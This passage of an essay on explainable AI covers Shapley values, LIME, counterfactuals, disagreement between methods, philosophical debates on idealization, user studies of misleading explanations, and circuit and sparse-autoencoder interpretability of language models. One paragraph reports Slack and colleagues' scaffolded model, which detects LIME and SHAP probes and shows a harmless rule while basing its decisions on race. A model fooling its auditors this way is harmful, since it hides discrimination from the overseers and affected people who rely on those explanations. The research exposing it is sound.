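| Reference applicant (income, debt) | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of debt |
|---|---|---|
| (45, 8) | −1 | 0 |
| (32, 4) | 0 | −1 |
| (45, 4) | −½ | −½ |

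The first two are straightforward because the applicants differ in only one respect. In the third, lowering the income from 45 to 32 changes nothing while the debt is still 4, and raising the debt to 8 then causes the rejection. If the debt is raised first, lowering the income causes the rejection instead. Each factor therefore accounts for a drop of 1 when it changes second and 0 when it changes first.

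All three explanations are correct, and no fact about the model determines which reference applicant is the right one. Averaging over many applicants still requires choosing a reference group, and a different group would give different values. If the group has four people like (45, 8) for each person like (32, 4), the values are −0.8 for income and −0.2 for debt.

### Which factors, and how near?

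The result also depends on how the input is divided into factors. Suppose the lender's form lists salary and bonus separately and the model adds them up. The reference applicant has a salary of 38, a bonus of 7 and debt of 4, while the rejected applicant has a salary of 32, no bonus and debt of 8. Their total incomes and debts are the same as in the third row of the table. The rejection occurs once the debt and either part of the income have switched to the rejected applicant's values. Debt tips the decision in four of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is −⅔. Salary and bonus get −⅙ each. Splitting income into two factors has reduced its share of the attribution from a half to a third, although the model makes the same decisions as before.

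LIME, the surrogate method based on altered copies of an input, also requires the user to choose a neighbourhood, meaning how different the copies should be from the input. Users could choose different neighbourhoods for the same applicant.

- With incomes from 30 to 34 and debts from 4 to 12, the model approves exactly the copies with debt of at most 5, so only debt seems to matter.
- With incomes from 22 to 42 and debts from 6 to 10, it approves exactly the copies with an income of at least 40, so only income seems to matter.
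- With incomes from 30 to 34 and debts from 6 to 10, it rejects every copy, so neither seems to matter.

The last result is true of that neighbourhood but useless to the applicant, who wants to know how to leave it.

### Which change is smallest?

Counterfactual explanations don't divide up blame, but they can still be selective. Suppose a rejected loan applicant would have got the loan by either raising their income to 40 or cutting their debt to 5. A lender that mentions only one of these changes has to choose which, and a common approach is to give the smallest change.

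Deciding which change is smaller requires a way to compare income with debt. In dollars, cutting the debt by 3,000 is a smaller change than raising the income by 8,000. As a percentage of the applicant's current figures, raising the income is the smaller change, at 25% against 37.5% for the debt. One could also compare each change with how much that factor varies among applicants, but then the advice depends on who else applied.

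Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan drew attention to this and other hidden assumptions in 2020. One is that a person can act to change one number without affecting anything else. The applicant might raise their income by changing jobs, but a lender that also considers time in the current job could count the move against them. Another is that the factors matter only for this decision, but someone who pays off debt with savings may then struggle to pay rent. The advice also assumes the model will stay the same. If the lender raises the income threshold to 42 before the applicant reapplies with an income of 40, following a true explanation will not have helped.

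### When methods disagree

Since these choices are open, different methods should often explain the same decision differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how often this happens in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Almost all thought the numerical scores were not comparable between methods.

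Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three factors in common score 0.6. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only factors in the same position on both lists. The researchers used the measures to compare LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes.

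The methods often disagreed. One neural network used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether COMPAS, the court risk tool, would label them high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a network that sorts news by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

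LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both scored patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on the size of the pieces being scored, though the two comparisons also involved different methods.

They also suggest that the methods disagree more on complex models because each is more likely to be false in its own way. That may be part of the reason, but true explanations can disagree too. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently disagreed with Gradient × Input. The two can disagree even for the first lender in this report, whose score was income minus twice debts. An extra thousand dollars of income raises the score by 1 and an extra thousand of debt lowers it by 2, so plain gradients rank debt first. Gradient × Input multiplies these rates by the applicant's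 actual figures. For the applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 18 (in thousands), that gives 40 and −36, so income comes first. Plain gradients rank the factors by the effect of a small change, while Gradient × Input ranks them by how much each contributed to the score compared with having no income and no debt.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations from different methods to about 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Someone who knew what each method compares could sometimes do better by choosing the method that fits the question.

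A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), instead trains models for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy. Developers can then adjust how much the methods disagree. This could spare users some confusion, but it works by changing the model, and two methods that agree may both be wrong or both explain something the user didn't ask about.

### Letting readers choose

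Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, use people's judgments to decide which parts of an explanation to emphasize. People mark which features they consider relevant in a few examples. A second model learns from these answers to predict which features a reader would consider relevant in new cases, and the system gives those features priority.

Lai and colleagues tested selective explanations on a task in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its prediction. In the first experiment, with 118 participants, people either chose relevant words themselves or criticized the AI's choices. In the second, with 161 participants, a panel of similar people provided this input instead. They found evidence that selective explanations improved decisions and made people less likely to follow the AI when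 it was wrong. Participants also felt they understood the model better. Those who gave their own input found the AI more useful, but their workload increased.

The drop in over-reliance is encouraging, because earlier studies had found that explanations can make people more likely to follow a model's mistakes. Perhaps a wrong prediction looks less convincing when words that readers consider irrelevant no longer stand out. The feeling of understanding is harder to interpret. If a model's predictions about reviews depend on an irrelevant word, such as the name of a cinema, this kind of selection would tend to make that word less prominent, even though someone checking the model needs to see it. Lai and colleagues recognize that different uses call for different selection goals, and their framework also allows for selecting what is abnormal or what people can change.

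### True answers to someone's question

Woodward argues that explanations can be objective even if the choice of what to show depends on people's interests. Once we have specified the question, whether an answer is correct can be an objective matter. For example, "Compared with an applicant who earns 45 and owes 8, you lost the loan because of your income" is true regardless of who says it or who benefits.

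Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, goes further and argues that the causes themselves can be chosen in a principled way, by trading off an explanation's abstractness against its stability. On one reading of stability, high debt is the better explanation for our applicant, because it would also lead to rejection for 80% of the lender's applicants, whereas low income would do so for only 20%. But in a population where most people had high debt and high incomes, low income would be the more stable explanation. So the principle narrows the choice, but someone still has to decide which population to use.

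The choice of which parts to show can serve one party more than another. A bank that sells debt consolidation might prefer to explain a loan refusal by the applicant's debt. The applicant might prefer to hear about whichever change they could make sooner, and a regulator might want a comparison with similar applicants of another race. At worst, a lender could pick the comparison that best hides an unfair rule. None of these explanations would need to be false, and an applicant who heard only "your income was too low" could not tell that there had been a choice.

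If the lender stated the comparison along with the answer, the applicant could at least ask for a different comparison. In this case, the lender could give both counterfactuals in one sentence. But if a model uses a hundred factors, there are 4,950 pairs that might be worth changing together, which is more than an applicant would want to read about.

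## Does leaving things out make an explanation misleading?

A rejected applicant who is told only "your income was too low" may conclude that their debts didn't matter. If the debts did matter, the applicant now believes something false even though the lender said nothing false. How much the explanation is to blame depends on what it leaves out and on what people tend to infer from the omission.

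### Omission, idealization and fabrication

A street map that leaves out the sewers is incomplete, but what it shows is accurate. The London Underground map also distorts the layout of the tunnels, as Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs*. This distortion is an idealization. The designers drew neat lines on purpose, because passengers need to know where to change trains, not which way the tunnels bend. Passengers who use the map to judge walking distances will sometimes be badly wrong.

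Fabrication means giving a false account that hides the truth. Sullivan cites work from 2020 in which Dylan Slack and colleagues made LIME and SHAP produce such accounts. These methods feed a model altered copies of a person's data, many of which look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues built a model that detected the altered copies and applied a harmless rule to them, but based its decisions about real people on race. As a result, the explanations showed only the harmless rule.

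Explanations can also deceive without anyone intending it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces some deception to how technical limitations, people's biases and organisations' priorities interact.

Omission and idealization are harder to tell apart in explanations of AI than on maps. Suppose LIME produces a chart of three factors for a model that uses twenty. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reads such a chart as representing the influence of the other seventeen as zero, which is false if they have any influence. But a reader could also take the chart as a list of only the top three factors, which would make it incomplete but true.

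### A story instead of the reason

A manager might hire a friend and later point to the friend's excellent degree. The degree may be a good reason to hire this person, but it isn't why the manager did it. Philosophers call the reason someone acted on a motivating reason, and a reason that would justify the act a normative reason. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that post hoc explanations are presented as giving motivating reasons but give, at most, normative ones. They would rather have institutions justify automated decisions than explain them.

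Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and, before rejecting it, restates it as an argument with three premises:

1. The surrogate does not compute the same function as the original model.
2. The surrogate sometimes gives different answers from the original.
3. If both of these are true, the surrogate probably does not provide much understanding of the original.

If the premises are true, surrogates probably don't help us understand models much. Babic and co-authors had already made a stronger claim in 2021, that post hoc explanations lead to "ersatz understanding", a false impression that we understand. Fleisher claims less, so the argument is harder to refute. Its first two premises are also hard to deny because, as Rudin argued, a surrogate that always agreed with the original model could replace it.

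Babic and colleagues use geometry to support the objection. A straight line that touches a curve at one point can't stay close to the curve everywhere. They imagine two loan applicants who would get different explanations from the same model.

Suppose a lender requires an income of at least 20 + debt²/10, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Steve earns 28 and owes 10. He would need an income of 30, so the lender rejects him. Near that level of debt, the required income rises by about 2 for each extra 1 of debt. The straight line that fits best there is 10 + 2 × debt, which touches the lender's curve only where debt is 10. Stacey earns 18 and owes 2. She would need only 14 under Steve's line, so it predicts approval, but the lender requires 20.4 and rejects her.

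The line can even mislead Steve. It implies that Steve could get the loan by cutting the debt to 9, because the required income would then be 28. The true figure is 28.1, so the lender would reject Steve again for being $100 short of the required income.

Still, the example doesn't show that Steve's explanation is a mere story. A line fitted near Stacey would rise by only 0.4 for each extra 1 of debt. It is flatter than Steve's because the lender really does penalize extra debt more heavily in people who already owe a lot. Each line is roughly right for debts close to that applicant's, but badly wrong if taken as the lender's general rule or as its actual calculation, which squares the debt rather than doubling it.

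Babic and colleagues also understate what LIME does when they describe it as finding a linear model that would have rejected Steve too. A model that rejects every applicant would fit that description. LIME's linear model has to match the original model's outputs on many altered copies of Steve's application, and the copies closest to the real one count most.

The objection holds only for the model's mechanism. A surrogate that fits the model well near Steve is evidence about what would change the decision, but the model may have reached that decision by very different steps. If "the reason" means the steps the model took, a surrogate doesn't provide it.

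### Falsehoods that help scientists

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but denies the third, because many scientific models satisfy both conditions and still give understanding. One is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to its amount n, using a constant R. The model behind the law falsely treats molecules as perfectly elastic balls that take up almost no space and never attract one another. A more complicated formula, the van der Waals equation, corrects for the molecules' volume and attraction and is accurate in more situations. Yet a student who learns only the ideal gas law understands something new about why a sealed can may burst in a fire.

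Fleisher's other example, from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, departs much further from the truth. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and a bat that has found blood will regurgitate some for a bat that hasn't. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game, in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes that bats reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. Potochnik argues that these false assumptions are necessary because the chance events of real reproduction would otherwise obscure the pattern biologists want to see.

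According to Fleisher, LIME's falsehoods serve similar purposes. They make the model simple enough to grasp, mark some features as unimportant, and draw attention to the patterns people care about. In one well-known case, a classifier was good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but LIME's explanation highlighted the snow in the background rather than the animal. The explanation was false as an account of the network's arithmetic, but it was enough to reveal that the classifier would fail on a husky in the snow.

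The explanation in this example would have been worthless if the snow had not affected the label, which anyone could check by covering up the snow and running the network again. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* uses the term "moderate factivists" for philosophers who hold that understanding can include some falsehoods as long as its central claims are true. Catherine Elgin goes further and holds that "felicitous falsehoods" are an essential part of scientific understanding, and Páez applies this idea to simplified models of AI systems. The moderate view seems enough to defend LIME here, since the central claim is that the snow mattered, not that the network is linear.

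Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues noticed the same resemblance between surrogates and scientific models but, as Fleisher reports, concluded that most such methods probably can't give understanding. So the resemblance alone doesn't settle whether they can.

### Which details are worth having?

Some philosophers think leaving things out makes an explanation better, even when the explainer could easily include them. Michael Strevens, whose view Sullivan applies to AI, holds that a good explanation isolates the factors that make a difference to what happened, and that the explainer may remove or distort everything else. We can check whether enough remains by seeing whether the event still follows from what the explanation states.

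The earlier applicant earned $32,000 and owed $8,000, and needed either an income of at least $40,000 or a debt of at most $5,000. The explanation "You earn less than $40,000 and owe more than $5,000" is enough to derive the rejection. Giving the exact debt instead would make the explanation more detailed but slightly worse, because it would no longer show that the applicant would also have been rejected with a debt of $7,000.

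Strevens's test also distinguishes good idealizations from bad ones, and the same sentence can be a good idealization for one applicant and a bad one for another. "You need a score above 10" is wrong only about applicants under 25, for whom the first lender has a stricter rule. That rule makes no difference to a 30-year-old's application but may decide a 24-year-old's.

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that understanding something means having a compact representation of it from which one can generate the information one needs. This would explain why someone who has three rules for tic-tac-toe understands how to play better than someone who has a list of every possible game. On this view, the quality of an explanation also depends on how it will be used. For example, a customer who will only ask about people over 25 loses nothing by forgetting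 the age rule.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan argued in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that extra detail improves a mechanistic explanation only if it is relevant to the contrast we are asking about. They rejected the idea that people who study mechanisms, such as the circuits inside a network, must want as much detail as possible. If we ask why a network labelled a photograph "wolf" rather than "husky", the neurons that respond to snow are relevant, but neurons that respond the same way to both animals aren't, no matter how much they help the network recognize that the photograph contains an animal.

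Disagreement remains about details that do make a difference. Craver and Kaplan hold that adding relevant detail makes an explanation better, other things being equal. Potochnik's bat model leaves out the chance events of reproduction because they affect the result and would obscure the pattern. I think the difference comes from two reasonable standards, one for how much of the mechanism an explanation captures and the other for how much a person can take from it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that detects fake reviews, applies the second standard in describing good explanations as necessarily incomplete but sufficient for a particular context.

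Whichever standard we use, the explainer has to know what is safe to leave out. The lender knows its own age rule, but people who explain a neural network often don't know whether the network has such a rule.

### Knowing where an approximation fails

Fleisher notes that scientists understand the limits of the ideal gas law well. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C, the law agrees with the van der Waals equation to within half a percent in a 25-litre container, but gives a pressure about 25% higher in a half-litre container. An engineer only has to learn once that the law becomes unreliable at high pressure to know when to use another equation.

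Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the national health institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed it. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods that make calculation easier, but the Dutch model distorted how much each source contributed, which is what people wanted to learn from it.

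Sullivan argues that leading feature attribution and counterfactual methods often fail in this way too. Sullivan also cites tests in which the best attribution method agreed with the original model nearly 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. A surrogate that is wrong in roughly one case in seven could still be useful if its errors fell in a known region, as the gas law's do. If the errors can occur anywhere, a user can't tell which cases to exclude.

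People who explain AI models can at least check a surrogate against the original as often as they like, but each applicant gets a separate line with its own range, so there is no single boundary to learn. Fleisher says we should judge surrogates as we judge scientific models, by their predictions and other evidence, and concedes that many current uses may not be well supported. The conclusion is only that nothing rules out such explanations in principle.

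Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that an approximate explanation can justify scientific claims if researchers state its limits and test it within them, a standard Oh calls "bounded factivity". Oh explicitly excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, and cites evidence that many popular methods fall into this group.

Oh adds that we trust human experts whose explanations are reconstructions too. In studies by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, the reasoning experts reported often didn't match where they directed their attention. Oh's point is a good argument for relying on the judgment of an expert or a model with a good record, but a weaker one for trusting their explanations. If a chess master's moves are excellent but the stated reasons are made up afterwards, a student should copy the moves and be wary of the reasons.

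Even if developers learn exactly where a surrogate fails, the loan applicant also needs to know where it fails, or at least that it has limits. Experiments can test whether ordinary users notice what an explanation leaves open.

### What people read into true explanations

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They explained only models simple enough to read directly, so every explanation was faithful and any misunderstanding had another cause. The models predicted whether a person was at high risk of a disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). About half of the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, which works like a flow chart, and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression,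 a formula that weights the measurements and adds them up.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation.

- A feature importance chart had a bar for each measurement, showing how much the model relied on it overall.
- A decision surface was a graph of how one person's prediction would change if two measurements changed and the others stayed the same.
- A counterfactual gave a change that would have reversed the prediction, such as a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29.
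- The model itself appeared as a tree or as an equation with a table of its weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false. The other sounded related, but the correct answer was "impossible to infer". For example, after the counterfactual about glucose and BMI, participants judged the statement that these two measurements had influenced the result more than any others. The counterfactual doesn't imply this, because a change in some other measurement might have had a larger effect.

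| Explanation | Right about what it settled | Right about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so for three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance at noticing that something was missing.

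Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understood best were also the most likely to mislead them. In support of this, participants understood the chart and the graph much better than the counterfactuals and over-read both significantly more. But participants found the model itself hardest to understand, and they over-read it about as often as the chart and the graph, with no statistically significant difference. Being easy to understand therefore can't be the whole cause of over-reading.

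The result for the model itself is odd in another way, because a full tree or equation determines every prediction the model makes. One supposedly unanswerable statement was that blood pressure had the most impact on a person's result. It is unanswerable because "most impact" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a comparison, just as Shapley values require a choice of reference applicants. Participants who missed this made a subtler mistake than failing to notice an omission.

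Prior knowledge may also have inflated the errors for the feature importance chart. The bars show how much the model uses BMI but not whether a high BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk of diabetes. Participants judged whether raising BMI along with another measurement would raise that risk. Many people know that obesity is a risk factor for diabetes, so some participants may have answered from general knowledge without misreading the chart. This would still be a problem in practice, because people who fill the gaps with what they already believe won't discover that a model has learned something strange.

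People who did well on the statements that the explanations settled did no better on those they left open. For the feature importance chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were significantly more confident than those who realized they couldn't. More educated participants did better on both kinds of statement.

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found something similar with everyday objects. They asked people how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Xuan and colleagues report that Michael Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion among people who read AI explanations, who drew conclusions about the whole model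 after seeing which factors influenced a single decision.

These results weaken the comparison with the gas law. A physicist who uses the law has usually learned when not to use it. Most of the people in these experiments had no such training, and they are more like the people who receive explanations of loan decisions or medical predictions.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Over-reading matters less if explanations help people notice when a model is wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this for image classifiers in *HIVE*, which included 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They didn't see the predicted label and mostly weren't experts on the subject, so they had to rely on the explanation.

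On average, participants believed about 60% of the wrong predictions, compared with 71% of the correct ones. The worst result came from GradCAM, a post hoc method that colours the regions of an image that contributed to the prediction. With photographs of birds, participants believed 67.2% of the wrong predictions it explained. They still believed 53.6% of the wrong predictions with the best method, ProtoPNet, a model designed to be interpretable, which compares parts of a photograph with typical examples from its training data.

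In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels and had to choose the correct label. With GradCAM explanations of bird images, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was correct. When it was wrong, they succeeded 26.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the explanations hardly helped in the cases where a person most needed to overrule the model.

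Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, people's tendency to accept evidence for what they already believe. We can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations contributed, because no group judged the predictions without them. Such a group would have had neither a label nor an explanation, and so nothing to judge. The experiment also tested only whether people believed wrong predictions, not whether they misunderstood what the explanations left out. A heat map can be perfectly faithful even when the prediction is wrong, because it only shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction. People still seem to have taken it as support for the answer.

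The study also shows that models designed to be readable can still need selective explanations. ProtoTree, another of the models, classifies birds with a tree of 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues showed people the model's earlier choices and let them make only the last two. Participants understood decision trees well enough to give 86.5% correct answers on a simple practice example, but in the first task they did not reliably beat chance with ProtoTree.

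Participants still wanted explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses, where relying on a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

False explanations can harm people's reasoning even after the decision is made. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) studied 160 people who worked with an AI adviser. When the adviser gave correct advice with an incorrect explanation, people picked up flawed ways of reasoning and did worse at the task once they no longer had the adviser. The study tested false explanations, not incomplete ones, but it bears on idealization. A surrogate can reach the same answer as the original by a method that doesn't work in other cases, and a user who learns that method may keep using it.

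A well-presented explanation can still mislead, because the qualities that make an explanation clear also make it convincing when it is fabricated. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people are vulnerable to any output that follows the recommended practices for explanations, and they demonstrated the problem in a user study of deceptive explanations.

### More detail, or a second explanation?

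Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested whether omitting less helps people understand a system in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a small 2013 study of a music recommender. They varied how complete the explanations were and how exactly they described the way the recommender worked. More complete explanations helped people form accurate ideas of the system, and completeness seemed to matter more than exactness. People also found oversimplified explanations more mentally demanding and trusted them less.

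This seems to conflict with the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, in which seeing the entire model helped people least. But Kulesza and colleagues explained several aspects of the recommender in ordinary terms, whereas Xuan and colleagues gave people a raw tree or an equation. More information helps if people can understand it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* warns against both faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly ones only weakly connected to what the model did.

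Another option is to add a warning, such as "these are not necessarily the most important factors." Xuan and colleagues doubt that such warnings would be enough, because an explanation leaves too much open for anyone to list it all, and it isn't clear that people would know how to apply the warnings. This seems too pessimistic. Experiments like theirs show which false conclusions people draw, and a warning could cover only the most common ones.

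Xuan and colleagues prefer to combine explanations so that each fills a gap in the other, an idea they develop in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025). For example, someone shown a counterfactual about glucose and BMI would have less reason to assume that these two measurements matter most if they also saw a feature importance chart. But people in the experiment read too much into the feature importance chart at least as often as they did with any other explanation. Adding the chart could correct the mistake about which measurements matter and encourage a new one about whether they raise or lower the risk.

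## How is the missing part measured, and how large is it?

Researchers who explain a neural network have no list of what their explanation leaves out, so they estimate the missing part by experiment. They usually keep the parts of the network that the explanation mentions, switch off the others, and measure how much of the network's behaviour remains.

### Three tests for a circuit

The best-known example concerns GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

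GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 of these heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice, and others steer later heads away from "John". Heads called name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

They scored performance by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. The whole model averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". To switch off a head, they replaced its output with its average output on similar sentences that contained three different names. This average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name.

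Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) the same average when only the heads in circuit C are working. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit with a set of heads K switched off. Wang and colleagues set three tests.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** nothing else relevant lies outside the circuit, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
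- **Minimality:** no head is idle, so for every head v in the circuit there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness in this sense means only that the circuit's outputs match the model's, so a circuit could pass the test and still be a false account of how the model works. Subhash and colleagues complain that papers on explanation often use one term for several quantities, and "faithfulness" is a good example.

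The completeness test is meant to detect backup components that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model contains two separate groups of heads, each able to do the task alone. A circuit with only one group passes the faithfulness test. But if we switch that group off in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still does the task using the other group.

When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads in GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

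The final circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the model's, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. It did worse on completeness, which was tested by turning off the same heads in the circuit and the model and measuring the gap between their logit differences. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Randomly chosen subsets gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

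In the minimality test, every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original for some choice of K. This standard is lenient because the researchers could search, for each head, for a K that made it matter.

A smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the model's performance, or about 97% of it. This circuit had a better faithfulness score than the larger one, although it was less complete and its incompleteness was much easier to show.

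The 87% also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the network's other main components, its MLP layers, running throughout. These layers process the information at each word, and the model could not do the task when the researchers switched off every one except the first.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a completeness test that takes less computation, which removes the circuit from the model and measures how well the rest performs. If the rest still does the task, the circuit leaves out something that can do it.

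### The same circuit, different scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the GPT-2 circuit using other reasonable ways of switching parts off. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim about the circuit gave a median score well over 100%. Replacing a head's output with its output on one other sentence, instead of an average, lowered the score. Switching off the excluded heads at every word, instead of only at certain positions, also lowered it.

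The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 0.3. If we average first, the circuit scores 84% (4.3/5.1). If we calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, it scores 190% (the average of 80% and 300%). Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit too. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, where scores varied widely and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

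Some of this variation arises because each way of switching parts off measures something different. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that a name should come next. Replacing the output with an average keeps that information and removes only what varies from sentence to sentence. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros for studying how GPT-2 comes to produce a name at all, and averages for studying how it comes to produce one name rather than another.

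The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion about what neurons encode. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

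### Rewriting activity as features

Heads and neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so even a well-tested circuit can be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is meant to solve this by rewriting a network's activity as a sum of features, which are fixed patterns of activity that ideally each stand for one recognisable thing. One feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts that the model claimed to be the bridge when Anthropic's researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum.

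If x is the list of activity values at some point in the network, the autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's pattern and each f is its strength. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero for any given x. The difference x − x̂ is the part the features don't capture. A common measure of the reconstruction error is the squared size of this difference divided by the squared size of x.

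An autoencoder can miss something important even when its error is small. Suppose the activity consists of a "bridge" pattern with strength 10 and an unrelated "this is fiction" pattern with strength 1. If the autoencoder misses the second pattern, the error is 1²/(10² + 1²), or about 1%. But if the user asks whether the story really happened, the answer may depend entirely on the missed pattern.

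Researchers therefore also feed x̂ back into the network in place of x and measure how much worse it performs. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The features captured a lot, but the part they missed accounted for much of the improvement from the last 90% of that computing power.

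### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs use features to trace how a model produces a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps for building them.

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the MLP layers do to their input. Putting it in place of those layers gives a replacement model made of more readable parts.
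2. For a given prompt, they measure the gap between the transcoder's output and the original's at each point and add it back as an "error node". They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where each head gets its information, and hold them fixed. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
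4. They prune the features and connections that contribute little, and group similar features by hand.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a path in the graph from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the Texas step, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

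The graphs omit several things by design. They show what information the attention heads moved, but not why the heads moved it. An error node has no inputs, so tracing stops there. Default pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. In one graph, cutting the nodes from 236 to 27 lowered a completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. This score measures how much of the influence comes from features that remain in the graph. The simplified diagrams in the papers also leave out parts the researchers consider boring, such as features indicating that a prompt is about arithmetic, even though the model needs them.

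The error nodes are substantial. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a small 18-layer research model, the error was 11.5%, and without error nodes the replacement model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's only half the time. That test left out words that were easy for the model to predict, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

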